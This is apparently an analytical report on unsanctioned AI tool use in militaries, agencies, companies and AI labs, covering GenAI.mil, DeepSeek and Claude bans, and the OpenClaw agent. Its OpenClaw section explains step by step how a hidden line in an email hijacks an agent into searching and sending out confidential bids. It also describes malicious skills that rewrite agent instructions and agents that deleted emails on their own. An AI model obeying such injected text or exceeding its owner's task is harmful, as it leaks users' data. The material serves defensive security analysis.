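| March 2026 | Gemini agents, announced for unclassified work | 39 | Not published |
| 31 August 2026 | ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil | 45 | Over 1.7 million sign-ups for the whole site |

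The department has about three million staff, so more than half had signed up within nine months. No earlier official tool in these cases spread nearly as fast. But about 1.1 million people signed up in the first eight weeks and only about 600,000 in the next thirty, and the total counts anyone who signed up, even if they asked one question and never returned. The Pentagon has not published weekly user numbers, which would be much better evidence of whether the site has replaced public chatbots.

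The agents are harder to assess. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told Bloomberg in March that the agents would start on unclassified networks, where most users are, and move to classified and top-secret ones later (*Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work*, 2026). By July, instructors from the GenAI.mil task force were teaching sailors at Pearl Harbor to build agents.

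In September, however, an unnamed official complained to a reporter that GenAI.mil did not let users build agents or connect it to an inbox. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports both the training and the complaint. Perhaps the agents had not reached everyone, or the ones staff could build worked only inside the site. An agent that can't open a mailbox is much safer, because strangers can't email it instructions, but it also can't do the job that the procurement officer in the invented example installed hers to do.

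### How many staff use chatbots

The largest survey on the subject is the one of 48,000 people in which 44% admitted breaking their employer's AI policy and 61% had hidden their use. The University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG ran it online in 47 countries around the start of 2025. Canale and Soulis report that 58% of employees regularly used AI for work, and that free public tools were more common (70%) than tools from the employer (42%). At least 12% must therefore have used both, which fits the finding from Australia that official tools supplement public ones instead of replacing them.

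The 44% figure doesn't measure shadow AI, because an employee can break a policy with an approved tool, as Samsung's engineers did, or use an unapproved one at a firm that has no policy. People may also hide their use for reasons unrelated to rules, such as not wanting a manager to think a machine did the work. The sample covers every kind of employer, so it can't show whether civil servants behave differently. KPMG advises companies on managing AI, so it has a commercial interest in results that worry them.

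Figures from companies that sell AI or security software need more caution. Microsoft and LinkedIn surveyed 31,000 people in 2024 and found that 75% of knowledge workers used generative AI at work, and that 78% of those users brought their own tools. This implies that about 59% of knowledge workers brought their own, but some of their employers will have allowed it. IBM, which sells tools to detect shadow AI, found that organisations with a lot of it paid $670,000 more per breach on average. Those organisations may have had weaker security in general, which would explain part of the difference.

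Surveys of public servants are smaller. For *Generative AI is already widespread in the public sector* (2024), Bright and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 938 British professionals in education, health, social work and the emergency services. They found that 22% were using a generative AI system and only 32% thought their workplace had clear guidance. The survey did not cover ministries, and some of the use was surely permitted. Still, the 22% is close to the 27% that Butler reported for unsanctioned use among government professionals two years later.

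No armed force appears to have published a survey, so the nearest evidence on sensitive work comes from the Australian infrastructure operators. Some of the 32 senior staff who spoke to Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues guessed that 80% or 90% of their people used unapproved chatbots, though they could see only some of the use. One admitted using such a tool to prepare a technical report. Administrators with broad access to company systems also used them. Staff had uploaded engineering drawings and regulatory submissions, though one manager said the most sensitive systems were locked down and run by a few well-trained people.

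The one operator that reported no shadow AI had blocked unapproved tools soon after ChatGPT became popular. Early blocking may have worked there because staff never got into the habit of using the tools. Alternatively, staff may have used them on personal phones, as managers elsewhere feared, where the operator could not have seen it.

In a ministry without a good official tool, plausibly between a quarter and half of office staff had used a public chatbot for work by 2025. The lower end is based on what government staff admit in surveys, and the upper end on what employees in general admit.

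### Problems that continued after the official tools arrived

Bomb-disposal technicians in the American military rely on a library of procedures for making American and foreign weapons safe, some of it classified. Shortly after the Pentagon opened its generative AI platform, GenAI.mil, the military's bomb-disposal authority told them not to upload this material to any generative AI system, including GenAI.mil. DefenseScoop's *Military warns EOD techs against uploading ‘highly sensitive’ bomb disposal data* reported the warning in early 2026. Internal correspondence suggested that some users "may be attempting" to upload the procedures. A spokesperson said there were no known incidents.

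The case shows that some documents don't belong even in an approved chatbot. GenAI.mil keeps text away from the public version of a chatbot, but bomb-disposal manuals are secret even from most of the military. Brian Castner, a former bomb-disposal officer, explained that another country could learn from the manuals which of its weapons American technicians can and can't take apart. He also understood the appeal of putting them into an AI. Staff may reasonably assume that they can put anything from work into an approved chatbot, especially as some users complained of little guidance when GenAI.mil launched. The authority is now looking for an approved way to use AI on the manuals, which would do more than the warning to remove the temptation.

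The other prominent case involved Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. In January 2026 Politico reported that he had uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. The documents were unclassified but marked "for official use only", and the uploads set off automatic security alerts. The Department of Homeland Security, the agency's parent department, had its own chatbot and blocked ChatGPT for most staff at the time. Gottumukkala had obtained an exception, and the agency said his use was brief and authorised.

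He therefore had permission to use the tool, but it is doubtful that the permission covered documents with that marking. As in Hegseth's case, a senior official got an arrangement that ordinary staff could not. The uploads became known only because the alerts worked. If he had photographed the documents with his own phone and used ChatGPT there, the department's software would probably have detected nothing.

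Some staff also still prefer outside tools because they are better. The official who complained to Vincent about GenAI.mil pays for Anthropic's Claude at home, and claimed that it lets them finish in 20 minutes work that takes four hours on government systems. That is one anonymous person's estimate, and the official did not describe the work, which could have involved only public information. But the official also said GenAI.mil lacked agents, inbox access and a way for other software to call the model, which together amount to a personal agent. Adding ChatGPT and Grok did not supply these features.

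### The order to remove DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a free chatbot that matched some of the best American ones. The Navy banned it within days. A Pentagon IT agency blocked it before the end of the month, but Bloomberg reported that staff had by then connected work computers to the company's Chinese servers for at least two days. DeepSeek reached the Pentagon within about ten days of its release, though its Chinese ownership alone should have made staff hesitate, while flash drives and fitness trackers took years to get in, as far as anyone has documented.

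A rule for civilian agencies took much longer. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed an order on 24 July 2026 requiring them to remove DeepSeek from their systems and stop buying it, and the department posted notice of it on 19 October. *US orders civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems* (Stan, 2026) reports that the order also covers other firms' tools built on DeepSeek's models. Because DeepSeek publishes its models, another company can run them under its own name, and an agency could be using one without knowing.

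The department gave two reasons: Chinese law could force DeepSeek to hand over users' data, and the models might hide malware or security flaws. The first applies mainly to text sent to the company's own servers, and running a copy on an American server would avoid most of that risk, so only the second justifies banning the models everywhere.

The order does not show that staff were still using DeepSeek, since a department can ban a product as a precaution. Nobody has published a count of the copies that agencies removed. DeepSeek is probably easy to ban. All 27 Australian operators, including those that tolerated ChatGPT, had blocked it on government advice, and staff who lost it had other free chatbots that did the same job. A tool that staff prefer to its rivals would be harder to ban.

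### Withdrawing Claude

The Pentagon ran such a test in 2026, for reasons unrelated to leaks. Claude had been the first advanced language model on its classified networks, where Anthropic offered it with Palantir and Amazon. Until early 2026 it was the only one publicly known to be there. Lauren Kahn, a researcher and former Pentagon official, described it in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* as closer to a chatbot than an agent. It summarised large amounts of intelligence and had no connection to weapons. Much of this work ran through Maven, a Palantir system that helps staff analyse intelligence and pick out targets.

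The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Hegseth then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government usually applies to firms from hostile countries, and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with it. Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reported that he allowed six months to move the work to another provider.

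#### Exemptions and continued use

Within a week, the Pentagon allowed exemptions. *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Alper, 2026) describes a memo of 6 March from the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies. Units could keep Claude after 180 days only for work directly supporting national security operations where "no viable alternative exists", and had to submit a plan to reduce the risks. Davies told officials to begin the ramp-down with the most critical systems, such as those for nuclear weapons and missile defence. Contractors had to certify by the deadline that they had complied. A contracts lawyer doubted that most could certify this, because their software might contain open-source code written by Anthropic.

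Staff meanwhile kept using Claude in the war with Iran. TechRepublic's *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* relayed a CBS News report that Claude was summarising documents and helping with logistics. The order allowed six months for the move away from Claude, so this was not the defiance the headline suggests. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in mid-March that it would take more than a month even to start the move (Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)).

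Someone close to Palantir told Scientific American that replacing the model itself was simple. The surrounding work took longer because technicians had to disconnect Claude from each system separately and every replacement needed security approval. Staff had also learned by trial and error which of Claude's answers to double-check. Kahn worried that, at least at first, they would keep looking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones.

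On 10 September, about a week after the 180 days in Davies's memo ran out, Michael said that roughly 90% of the classified work had moved and that Maven had moved months earlier. On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude (BBC News Mundo, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026). Several sources told the BBC that staff had used it until the start of that month, including for operations against Iran (吳, *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*, 2026). The withdrawal took a little over seven months instead of six. The Pentagon hasn't published its exemptions, so it is unclear whether the extra month was allowed.

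Accounts conflict on how disruptive the switch was. Michael said the move had "been great" and that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said there had been no operational impact (Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Michael had led the failed talks with Anthropic, and Sankar's company needed to keep its customer. A former defence official told the BBC that removing such a deeply embedded model would be painful. No one has published a comparison of analysts' speed or accuracy before and after the switch.

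#### The courts

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. A federal judge in California stopped the government from enforcing the wider ban while the case went on. The D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the Pentagon's label because it was reluctant to manage military purchasing during a war. MeriTalk explained that under the two rulings Anthropic could not work on Pentagon contracts, but other agencies could still use Claude, and so could defence contractors in work that was not for the Pentagon.

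By June, civilian agencies were asking for Mythos, a newer Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, but the White House had not given them guidance on whether they could have it (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House*). Staff may be less sure of the rules when a court has blocked a ban than when there was never a ban.

The final rulings also split. In late August the California judge ruled for Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's record justifying its actions "slim". On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the label, two to one. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority held that weighing the risks of new technology was the secretary's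 responsibility. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November.

Seventeen former national security officials supported it, arguing that the label was a pretext for punishing a company that had refused the government's demands, as Vincent reported in October. Only the D.C. Circuit can hear challenges under that law, so its decision applies to every defence contractor unless the full court or the Supreme Court changes it. For now the Pentagon does not use Claude, and the California ruling protects Claude's use elsewhere in the government unless the government wins an appeal.

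#### What the withdrawal tested

The Pentagon removed a tool that its staff relied on, in wartime and only about a month late. It could do this because Claude ran on servers that the Pentagon and its contractors controlled, so analysts on classified networks could not turn the model back on once technicians had switched it off. The analysts also had a replacement on the same screen, unlike the officers who had to give up their flash drives in 2008.

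Neither condition holds for a private account. Hegseth's order did not forbid staff to buy Claude for themselves, and the official who preferred it to GenAI.mil was still paying for it in September, more than six months after the order. Using it on non-public information would be a different matter, but the Pentagon would have little chance of detecting that on a home computer. An institution can evidently withdraw an official agent in much the same way, but not a personal one that an employee installed at home.

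### The five-date record

The Claude withdrawal is not in the record because staff there were using an approved tool.

| | Samsung | US Defense Department | US Department of Homeland Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool available | 30 November 2022 | 30 November 2022 | 30 November 2022 |
| First known use inside | March 2023, with permission | By September 2023, when the Space Force paused it | By summer 2025, Gottumukkala's uploads; earlier use is very likely |
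| First public harm | Spring 2023, press reports of the three leaks | None documented | January 2026, Politico's report on the uploads |
| First specific rule | March 2023, the warning about confidential information; May 2023, the ban | September 2023, the Space Force's pause and the Navy's advice | October 2023, a policy that set conditions for using commercial chatbots and barred staff from entering non-public data; by summer 2025, the block on ChatGPT for most staff |
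| First known breach after the rule | March 2023, the leaks themselves; none documented after the ban | January 2025, DeepSeek on work computers, where a service's rules already forbade it | Summer 2025, if Gottumukkala's exception did not cover the documents |

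## OpenClaw in companies and Chinese state bodies

OpenClaw, a free program that anyone can install at home, can build agents and open an inbox, two things a Pentagon official complained that GenAI.mil could not do. A security firm found it inside companies in January 2026, and by March Chinese state bodies were reportedly ordering staff to declare it. The Chinese case is the closest so far to a direct test of how a government responds when personal agents reach its workforce.

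### How OpenClaw works

An owner installs OpenClaw on her computer and gives it orders through chat apps she already uses, such as WhatsApp, Telegram or Slack. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) traces a message through the program. An adapter for the chat app checks the sender against a list of permitted people, then passes the message to the gateway, a hub that connects OpenClaw's parts. The agent program combines the message with earlier conversation, the owner's standing instructions and any add-ons, and sends everything to a language model, usually on a company's servers. If the model's reply includes a command, the gateway forwards it to a process on the owner's computer, which runs it. Unless she confines commands to a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the machine, they can reach any file that she can.

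OpenClaw keeps the tokens and passwords it needs in unencrypted files. Balilti (2026) pointed out in *The Clawdbot (Moltbot) Enterprise AI Risk* that any program running under the owner's account can read those files. (Clawdbot and Moltbot were earlier names for OpenClaw.) Balilti works for Token Security, which sells software for finding and controlling such agents.

He also described a leak that needs no attacker. An employee links the agent on his home laptop to his company's Slack, then asks it over WhatsApp for last quarter's revenue. The agent searches Slack and sends the answer to WhatsApp, so confidential figures pass through a home computer and a consumer app without the company's monitoring detecting them.

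Owners extend OpenClaw with add-ons called skills, which they share on a public registry, ClawHub. A skill is mostly a text file of instructions for a job, such as checking in for a flight. OpenClaw treats these instructions as if the owner had written them, although anyone can upload a skill. According to *VeriGrey* (2026), the second most downloaded skill was one that lets the agent find and install other skills by itself. An owner who uses it may not know who wrote the instructions her agent follows.

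### From a hostile email to leaked data

If the procurement officer had installed OpenClaw, an attacker who wanted the bids for a contract she was running would need only her email address.

1. He sends her what looks like a routine supplier query. It includes a line, perhaps in white text, that tells any AI reading it to find messages about the contract and send them to a certain address.
2. The next morning the agent starts its usual summary. It opens her mailbox with the stored token and sends the new messages to the model, along with her instruction to summarise them.
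3. The model takes the hidden line as part of its orders and asks to search the mailbox for the contract.
4. The program runs the search. It cannot tell this request from one the officer wanted, because both come from the model in the same form.
5. The model asks to send the results to the attacker's address, and the program sends them.
6. The officer reads a normal-looking summary.

The attacker never broke into her computer. Suwansathit and colleagues call the third step context manipulation and found no equivalent in the standard catalogue of hacking techniques.

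The attack works only if the agent can read private data, reads text from strangers and can send something out. Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta", according to *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026). If the officer's agent could read her mail and save drafts but not send anything or open web addresses, the bids would stay in her mailbox, though a hidden line might still corrupt her summary. Few owners set up OpenClaw this way, because sending things is much of what they want it for.

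Some kinds of attack on OpenClaw succeed more often than others. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) tested the software with 205 attacks. When OpenClaw ran on GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, two of 11 attempts to gain initial access succeeded, and none of 12 attempts to run hostile code did. With both that model and Kimi-K2.5, it was poor at refusing to search the machine for useful information. These rates can't predict how many real attack emails would work, because the researchers chose the attacks and an attacker can send as many emails as he likes.

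### Flaws in the program itself

Researchers also found ordinary software bugs, filing 470 security advisories between 31 January and 15 April 2026, about six a day, according to Suwansathit and colleagues. The first 73 came from a coordinated audit. Another 150 arrived in the second half of February, while developers were still fixing the first batch.

The gateway accounted for 121 of the advisories, including seven critical ones. Another 119 concerned the chat adapters, which often identified people by details that users can change. For example, if the list of permitted people relied on display names, a stranger could gain access by adopting a name on the list. A further 77 concerned the filter that decides which commands may run. The filter checked a command's wording, and researchers kept finding other ways to write forbidden commands.

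Only 11 advisories concerned the text that the model reads, where prompt injection happens. This low count doesn't mean prompt injection is a minor problem, because advisories usually describe bugs that developers can fix. These figures don't measure the number of victims, and the total also depends on how many researchers were looking for bugs in OpenClaw, which was famous by then.

Some agents caused harm without an attacker. One user's agent sent hundreds of unwanted messages after gaining access to iMessage. The OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Causes Data Loss and Faces Major Security Breach* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press reports, also lists agents that deleted their owners' emails. It separately lists a flaw that let malicious websites take over agents on visitors' computers.

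### Malicious add-ons

Criminals published malicious skills on ClawHub within days of OpenClaw becoming popular. Koi Security, a security company, disclosed a coordinated campaign on 1 February 2026, and by 5 February another team had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to 12 accounts. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that the skills stole browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys that programs use to log in to other services. Attackers gave their skills names similar to those of popular skills and inflated the download counts. Publishing a skill required only a text file and an account more than a week old.

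Most of this was conventional malware delivered in a new way. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills and found that 607 offered a harmless-looking service but required the user or agent to first install another program, which was the malware. Two accounts had published 81% of them. A few skills used attacks more specific to agents, such as rewriting the agent's instructions so that it pursued the attacker's goals from then on.

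*From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) found 627 malicious skills among the 66,157 on ClawHub on 20 April, just under 1%. By 15 July only 23 of the 627 were still identifiable on the registry, but deleting a skill from the registry does not by itself remove it from computers that already have it.

The registry is less able to find the rest. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared the three automated scanners that check ClawHub and found that they disagreed about 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three had covered. Two security specialists then judged a sample of 180 skills without seeing the scanners' verdicts. The scanners caught between 22% and 61% of the skills that the specialists thought needed a human review, a broader category than malware. User feedback didn't make up for this, since 78% of the listings had no stars or comments.

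### How widely it spread

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version of OpenClaw on 24 November 2025. Few people noticed until late January 2026, when Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) reported that it had gained more than 85,000 stars in about a week on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Stars work like bookmarks, so they measure interest rather than use.

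| Date in 2026 | Measure |
|---|---|
| 29 January | More than 85,000 GitHub stars |
| 2 March | 247,000 GitHub stars |
| 20 March | 33,399 skills on ClawHub |
| 20 April | 66,157 skills |
| 22 June | 65,175 skills |
| 14 July | 68,096 skills |

The April count comes from *From Instructions to Exploits* and the other skill counts from Xiong and Zhang. Their counting methods may differ slightly, but together the counts suggest that the registry doubled in about a month and then almost stopped growing. Work on OpenClaw's code peaked in May and fell by more than half in June. These figures reflect the work of people who build OpenClaw and its skills, and use may have kept rising after that work slowed.

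The best-known figure on workplace use comes from Token Security, which found in late January, after less than a week of analysis, that staff at 22% of its customers were using the agent. Tarre (2026), in *Shadow AI assistant Clawdbot raises workplace risks*, correctly reported this on 29 January as a share of organisations. Business of Tech (2026) misreported it as "about 22% of employees", a much larger claim.

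The share of companies with at least one user can be much larger than the share of employees who use the tool. Suppose every customer had 1,000 staff, and each person had the same independent probability *p* of using OpenClaw. The chance that a company has at least one user is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^1000. Setting this to 22% gives a *p* of about 0.00025, or one employee in 4,000. With 100 staff per customer, it would be one in 400. The real rate could be higher, because users cluster in technical teams and Token Security may have missed some. But its customers had chosen to buy this kind of security software, so they probably use more new technology than a typical ministry. The finding is strong evidence that OpenClaw got into many companies within two months of its release, but almost no evidence of how many people in each were using it.

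Nobody appears to have published a later figure for the share of staff who use OpenClaw, but internet scans have counted exposed instances. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* cites an early scan that found more than 900 gateways that anyone could access without a password. *ASTELD* (2026) reports that by late March about 500,000 instances were reachable from the internet, and that attackers could have taken direct control of more than 15,000 of them by known methods.

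The half-million machines in the scan can't be converted into a number of people using OpenClaw at work. One enthusiast may run several, and the scan misses every agent behind a home router or company firewall, where a careful user would keep one. The scan does show that many owners had left a program with access to their files exposed to the open internet. *ASTELD* mainly blames how owners set it up, because the gateway should accept connections only from the owner's machine, whereas Chinese police experts blamed the default settings.

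### China's restrictions in March 2026

OpenClaw became especially popular in China, where people nicknamed it "lobster". China Briefing's *China Agentic AI OpenClaw Boom* (2026) credits official support for AI, low prices for using AI models and fierce competition between cloud companies. Developers and small businesses adopted it first. People could operate it through WeChat or Feishu, a workplace chat app, and someone without technical skills could install it in under an hour with guidance. Tencent, Alibaba and smaller AI companies released one-click versions.

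On 11 March Bloomberg reported that government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, had received notices in recent days warning them not to install OpenClaw on office devices. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* carried the full story, which describes several kinds of rule:

- Some staff at state banks and agencies could not install OpenClaw on office computers, or on personal phones that used the company's network.
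- Several organisations told staff who had already installed it to inform their superiors, who would check it and possibly remove it.
- Other notices allowed its use with prior approval.
- One source said the ban also covered the families of military personnel.

Parashuraman (2026) noted in *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* that Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, that two government bodies did not immediately reply to its questions, and that Reuters could not immediately verify the report. The main account is still credible because the government publicly gave similar advice that week. The claim that the restrictions extended to military families is less certain because it comes from one person.

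The extension would make sense as a security measure. An agent on a spouse's laptop could read family messages about a posting or return date even if the soldier complied. But an army can't inspect its soldiers' home computers as easily as its offices, and the report doesn't mention any means of enforcement.

The order to report installations is more promising, because it may reveal where the tool is installed if staff don't expect punishment. It could also have given Chinese authorities a count of the staff willing to admit using the tool, though the authorities have not published one. Pentagon officials declined to make that sort of count for messaging apps.

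#### Public warnings and local subsidies

On 10 March the national computer emergency centre publicly warned about OpenClaw's weak default settings, according to TechNode's *China cyber emergency center flags security risks in AI agent OpenClaw* (2026). The centre singled out web pages with planted instructions that make the agent leak data, The Hacker News (2026) reported. The next day, the industry ministry's vulnerability platform issued "six dos and six don'ts", according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026).

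The ministry platform advised companies to keep unapproved agents off their internal networks, run approved ones on a separate part of the network and keep full logs, according to the Chinese text in Huanqiu's *工信部:使用“龙虾”“六要六不要”!* (2026). It also advised users to require human approval before the agent deletes files or sends data, which would interrupt the chain that leaks the procurement officer's bids. Users were also told to avoid any skill that asks them to download a ZIP file, run a script or enter a password, which would have ruled out many of the fake prerequisites on ClawHub.

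The Ministry of State Security published a safety manual for users on 17 March (MLex, *China warns users of risks from 'OpenClaw' AI agent, urges tighter controls*, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* mentions a separate warning by the central bank. On 22 March the emergency centre and an industry association advised individuals to install OpenClaw only on a dedicated or isolated machine, not an everyday work computer (Cui, *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*, 2026).

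Meanwhile, local governments from Shenzhen to Wuxi were offering subsidies worth millions of yuan to companies that built products on OpenClaw. The two policies are compatible, because a city can support a local agent industry and still keep agents off its tax office's computers. But an official whose city was promoting the tool might easily conclude that the warnings were a formality. The notices that asked for prior approval are more consistent with the subsidies than a complete ban would be.

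#### What happened afterwards

Two of the largest state banks soon had official versions under their own control. Gu Shu, the chairman of Agricultural Bank of China, said in March that his bank had launched ABCClaw, which gathers and cross-checks data for loan officers and drafts their due diligence reports. By mid-April Postal Savings Bank of China was using PSBC-Claw to monitor news and give early warning of risks, according to *Lenders unveil own OpenClaw AI versions* (Jiang, 2026). ABCClaw appeared about four months after OpenClaw's release, while the American military took 18 months after ChatGPT's release to launch NIPRGPT.

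The banks' agents do narrow jobs, however. Neither bank described its agent as clearing employees' inboxes or running their errands, so employees who wanted that still had a reason to use OpenClaw. Jiang also cites Lou Feipeng, a researcher at Postal Savings Bank, who advised banks to start with small trials in low-risk areas.

The University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state institution, chose to manage OpenClaw's risks. Its checklist, *关于OpenClaw等开源AI智能体网络安全风险排查*, gives users a command for checking whether their agent is visible on the campus network, and tells them to turn on authentication, replace any exposed keys and never put secret research data into the program. The university evidently expected people on campus to be running it. Industrial companies received a sterner warning. Huanqiu reported that attackers could exploit more than 80 known flaws, and that companies should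 in principle not give OpenClaw control of whole systems.

It is unclear whether the March notices reduced use. No public source gives the number of installations that staff reported or removed, and nobody has documented an employee who kept using OpenClaw after a ban, or a leak from a state body that involved it. OECD's *Widespread Security Incidents and Risks from OpenClaw AI Agent in China* (2026), another AI-generated summary, refers to data leaks, takeovers and fraud across China by 10 March but names no victim. The lack of documented cases is also weaker evidence that none occurred than it would be in France or the United States, because reporters in China have much less freedom to investigate as Le Monde did with Strava.

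The case is more informative about how quickly authorities respond. Chinese authorities acted about six weeks after the late-January surge, and no one has shown that any state body had been harmed by then. The Pentagon took six months to issue an order on fitness trackers after the Strava map exposed its bases.

### Other countries and companies

Some private companies acted even sooner. By 7 February the South Korean technology firms Naver, Kakao and Danggeun had banned OpenClaw, according to the OECD's *Korean IT Firms Ban OpenClaw AI Agent Over Security Risks* (2026), also an AI-generated summary. Meta also restricted its staff's use of OpenClaw.

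Singapore's government took a more permissive approach. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026), issued on 28 May, acknowledged that such agents offer "real productivity benefits" and directed readers to a case study on deploying OpenClaw responsibly. Nobody has compared leaks or rates of use under the two approaches.

### Agents inside ordinary apps

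By late 2026 an employee no longer needed OpenClaw to have a personal agent. She could link a mainstream chatbot to her work accounts by choosing a service from a menu and logging in. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Security Risks to Watch* describes staff connecting Anthropic's Claude to Slack, GitHub and Google Drive. It argues that most of them want the tools to work together and don't think about how much access they are granting. The procurement officer reasoned the same way, but linking a chatbot takes much less effort.

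Microsoft's chief executive compared OpenClaw to a virus in February, but by May the company was internally testing a product based on it. OpenClaw 2.0, released on 30 August, was faster to install and had a simpler interface, but it still did not turn on the sandbox by default or encrypt stored passwords.

A mainstream agent avoids some of OpenClaw's problems. It normally runs on the vendor's servers, so the employee has no gateway to leave open and no folder of unencrypted passwords on her laptop. Her employer may also have more control, because its Slack or Google administrators can review and revoke the access that staff have granted. But the hostile email still works in principle against any agent that can read her mail and send data out. Restrictions that name OpenClaw, as the Chinese notices did, would not cover these agents.

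Good figures on these connections are as scarce as figures on OpenClaw. The closest are the vendor data on developers that Canale and Soulis cited. The share among government office staff is probably much lower.

### Western militaries and agencies

There is no publicly documented case of staff at a Western military or government agency connecting OpenClaw, or any other personal agent, to official work without approval. The agents known to be used there are official ones, such as those the Pentagon offered on GenAI.mil.

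This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened. Token Security found OpenClaw at its customers because it searched for it, and no agency has published a similar search. Troops could have broken the 2018 order on geolocation for years before reporters checked. An agent on a home computer is harder to spot than a run posted on a public map, and an agency that found one would have little reason to announce it.

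There is also reason to think such use really is rarer than in companies. Many government computers don't let staff install programs, and the Army's virtual phone keeps official mail off personal devices, so an agent running at home may have no official mail to read. These barriers are weakest where staff can open work mail in an ordinary browser or forward it to a private account.

### The five-date record

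| | Companies | Chinese state bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Tool available | 24 November 2025 | 24 November 2025 |
| First known use inside | Late January 2026, at 22% of Token Security's customers | March 2026, the Agricultural Bank's approved version; the order to report installations suggests earlier unapproved use |
| First public harm | 1 February 2026, the disclosure of skills that stole users' passwords, though not at a named company | None documented |
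| First specific rule | By 7 February 2026, the bans at Naver, Kakao and Danggeun | Early March 2026, the notices that Bloomberg reported |
| First known breach after the rule | None documented | None documented |

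## Personal agents inside AI laboratories

No Western ministry or armed force has reported an unapproved personal agent connected to official work. AI laboratories are more likely to have one, because their staff build agents and many use an official one all day. Early in 2026 the head of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, said that AI wrote nearly all of the company's code, according to Android Authority. Google's chief financial officer said the share at her company was about half.

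A laboratory therefore can't ban agents, as the South Korean firms banned OpenClaw, without stopping much of its own work. It has to specify which agents staff may use, through which accounts, on which machines and with what permissions. Unsanctioned use there mostly means using a rival's product, logging in with a personal account, running an agent at home, or giving an approved agent wider permissions than policy allows. The last is especially hard to spot. If an engineer gets tired of approving every command her coding agent proposes and switches the approvals off, a security team searching her laptop for forbidden software would find only the approved program.

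She already has access to a strong model, so she could also write a short agent program herself, which a ban on particular products would not cover.

### What a laboratory has to protect

A laboratory's most valuable files are usually its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine its output. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the company's permission and retrain it to remove its safeguards. A large model's weights fill hundreds of gigabytes or more, so the security team would have a fair chance of noticing an agent sending them out.

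Research methods are much smaller. A training recipe or a list of failed experiments fits in an email, and an agent that summarises a team's Slack channel might write one unasked. Laboratories also hold user data, such as people's conversations with a chatbot or, at Meta, their activity on its social networks. Google has to worry too about models its engineers could train on the company's private code to make a better coding tool. Android Authority notes that Google reportedly couldn't release such a model to the public.

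A Google engineer who uses Claude or ChatGPT sends text to a competitor, not just to a supplier, as a ministry would. A laboratory with a strong model of its own can keep the text in-house more easily than a ministry can, but an in-house agent is still vulnerable to prompt injection and can still make mistakes.

OpenAI limits how many employees can see sensitive projects and where they can discuss them, according to Futurism, which cites the Financial Times. It also keeps its computers off the wider internet unless someone approves a connection. OpenClaw would be of little use on such a computer, because it couldn't reach an outside model or its owner's chat apps without approval. OpenAI adopted these measures because it feared espionage, but they should also stop many well-meaning employees from connecting an outside agent.

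Controls like these don't extend to an employee's home. Kaspersky's *OpenClaw threats* points out that personal devices often store the settings for a company's private network, along with browser tokens for work email and internal tools. An agent running on the same device could use them.

Using a personal agent for convenience can also look like theft. In March 2024 the Justice Department announced charges against a Google engineer, Ding. The indictment accused him of moving the company's AI trade secrets from its network to his personal account. An honest engineer whose home agent copied her work notes every night would create similar traffic. The more employees do this, the harder it is for a security team to pick out a thief.

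### OpenClaw at Meta

On 18 February 2026, about three weeks after OpenClaw became popular, WIRED reported that a Meta executive had recently told his team to keep it off their regular work laptops or risk losing their jobs. The executive, who spoke anonymously, said the agent could cause a privacy breach in an otherwise secure environment (Hills, 2026, *Meta and Other Tech Firms Restrict OpenClaw Use Amid Mounting Security Fears*). His threat was much blunter than the Pentagon's reminders about messaging apps.

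It is less clear whether Meta banned OpenClaw company-wide. OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026), an AI-generated summary, lists Meta among the companies with a ban, but the executive described an order to his own team. That order reportedly covered only work laptops, so an employee could obey it and still run OpenClaw at home.

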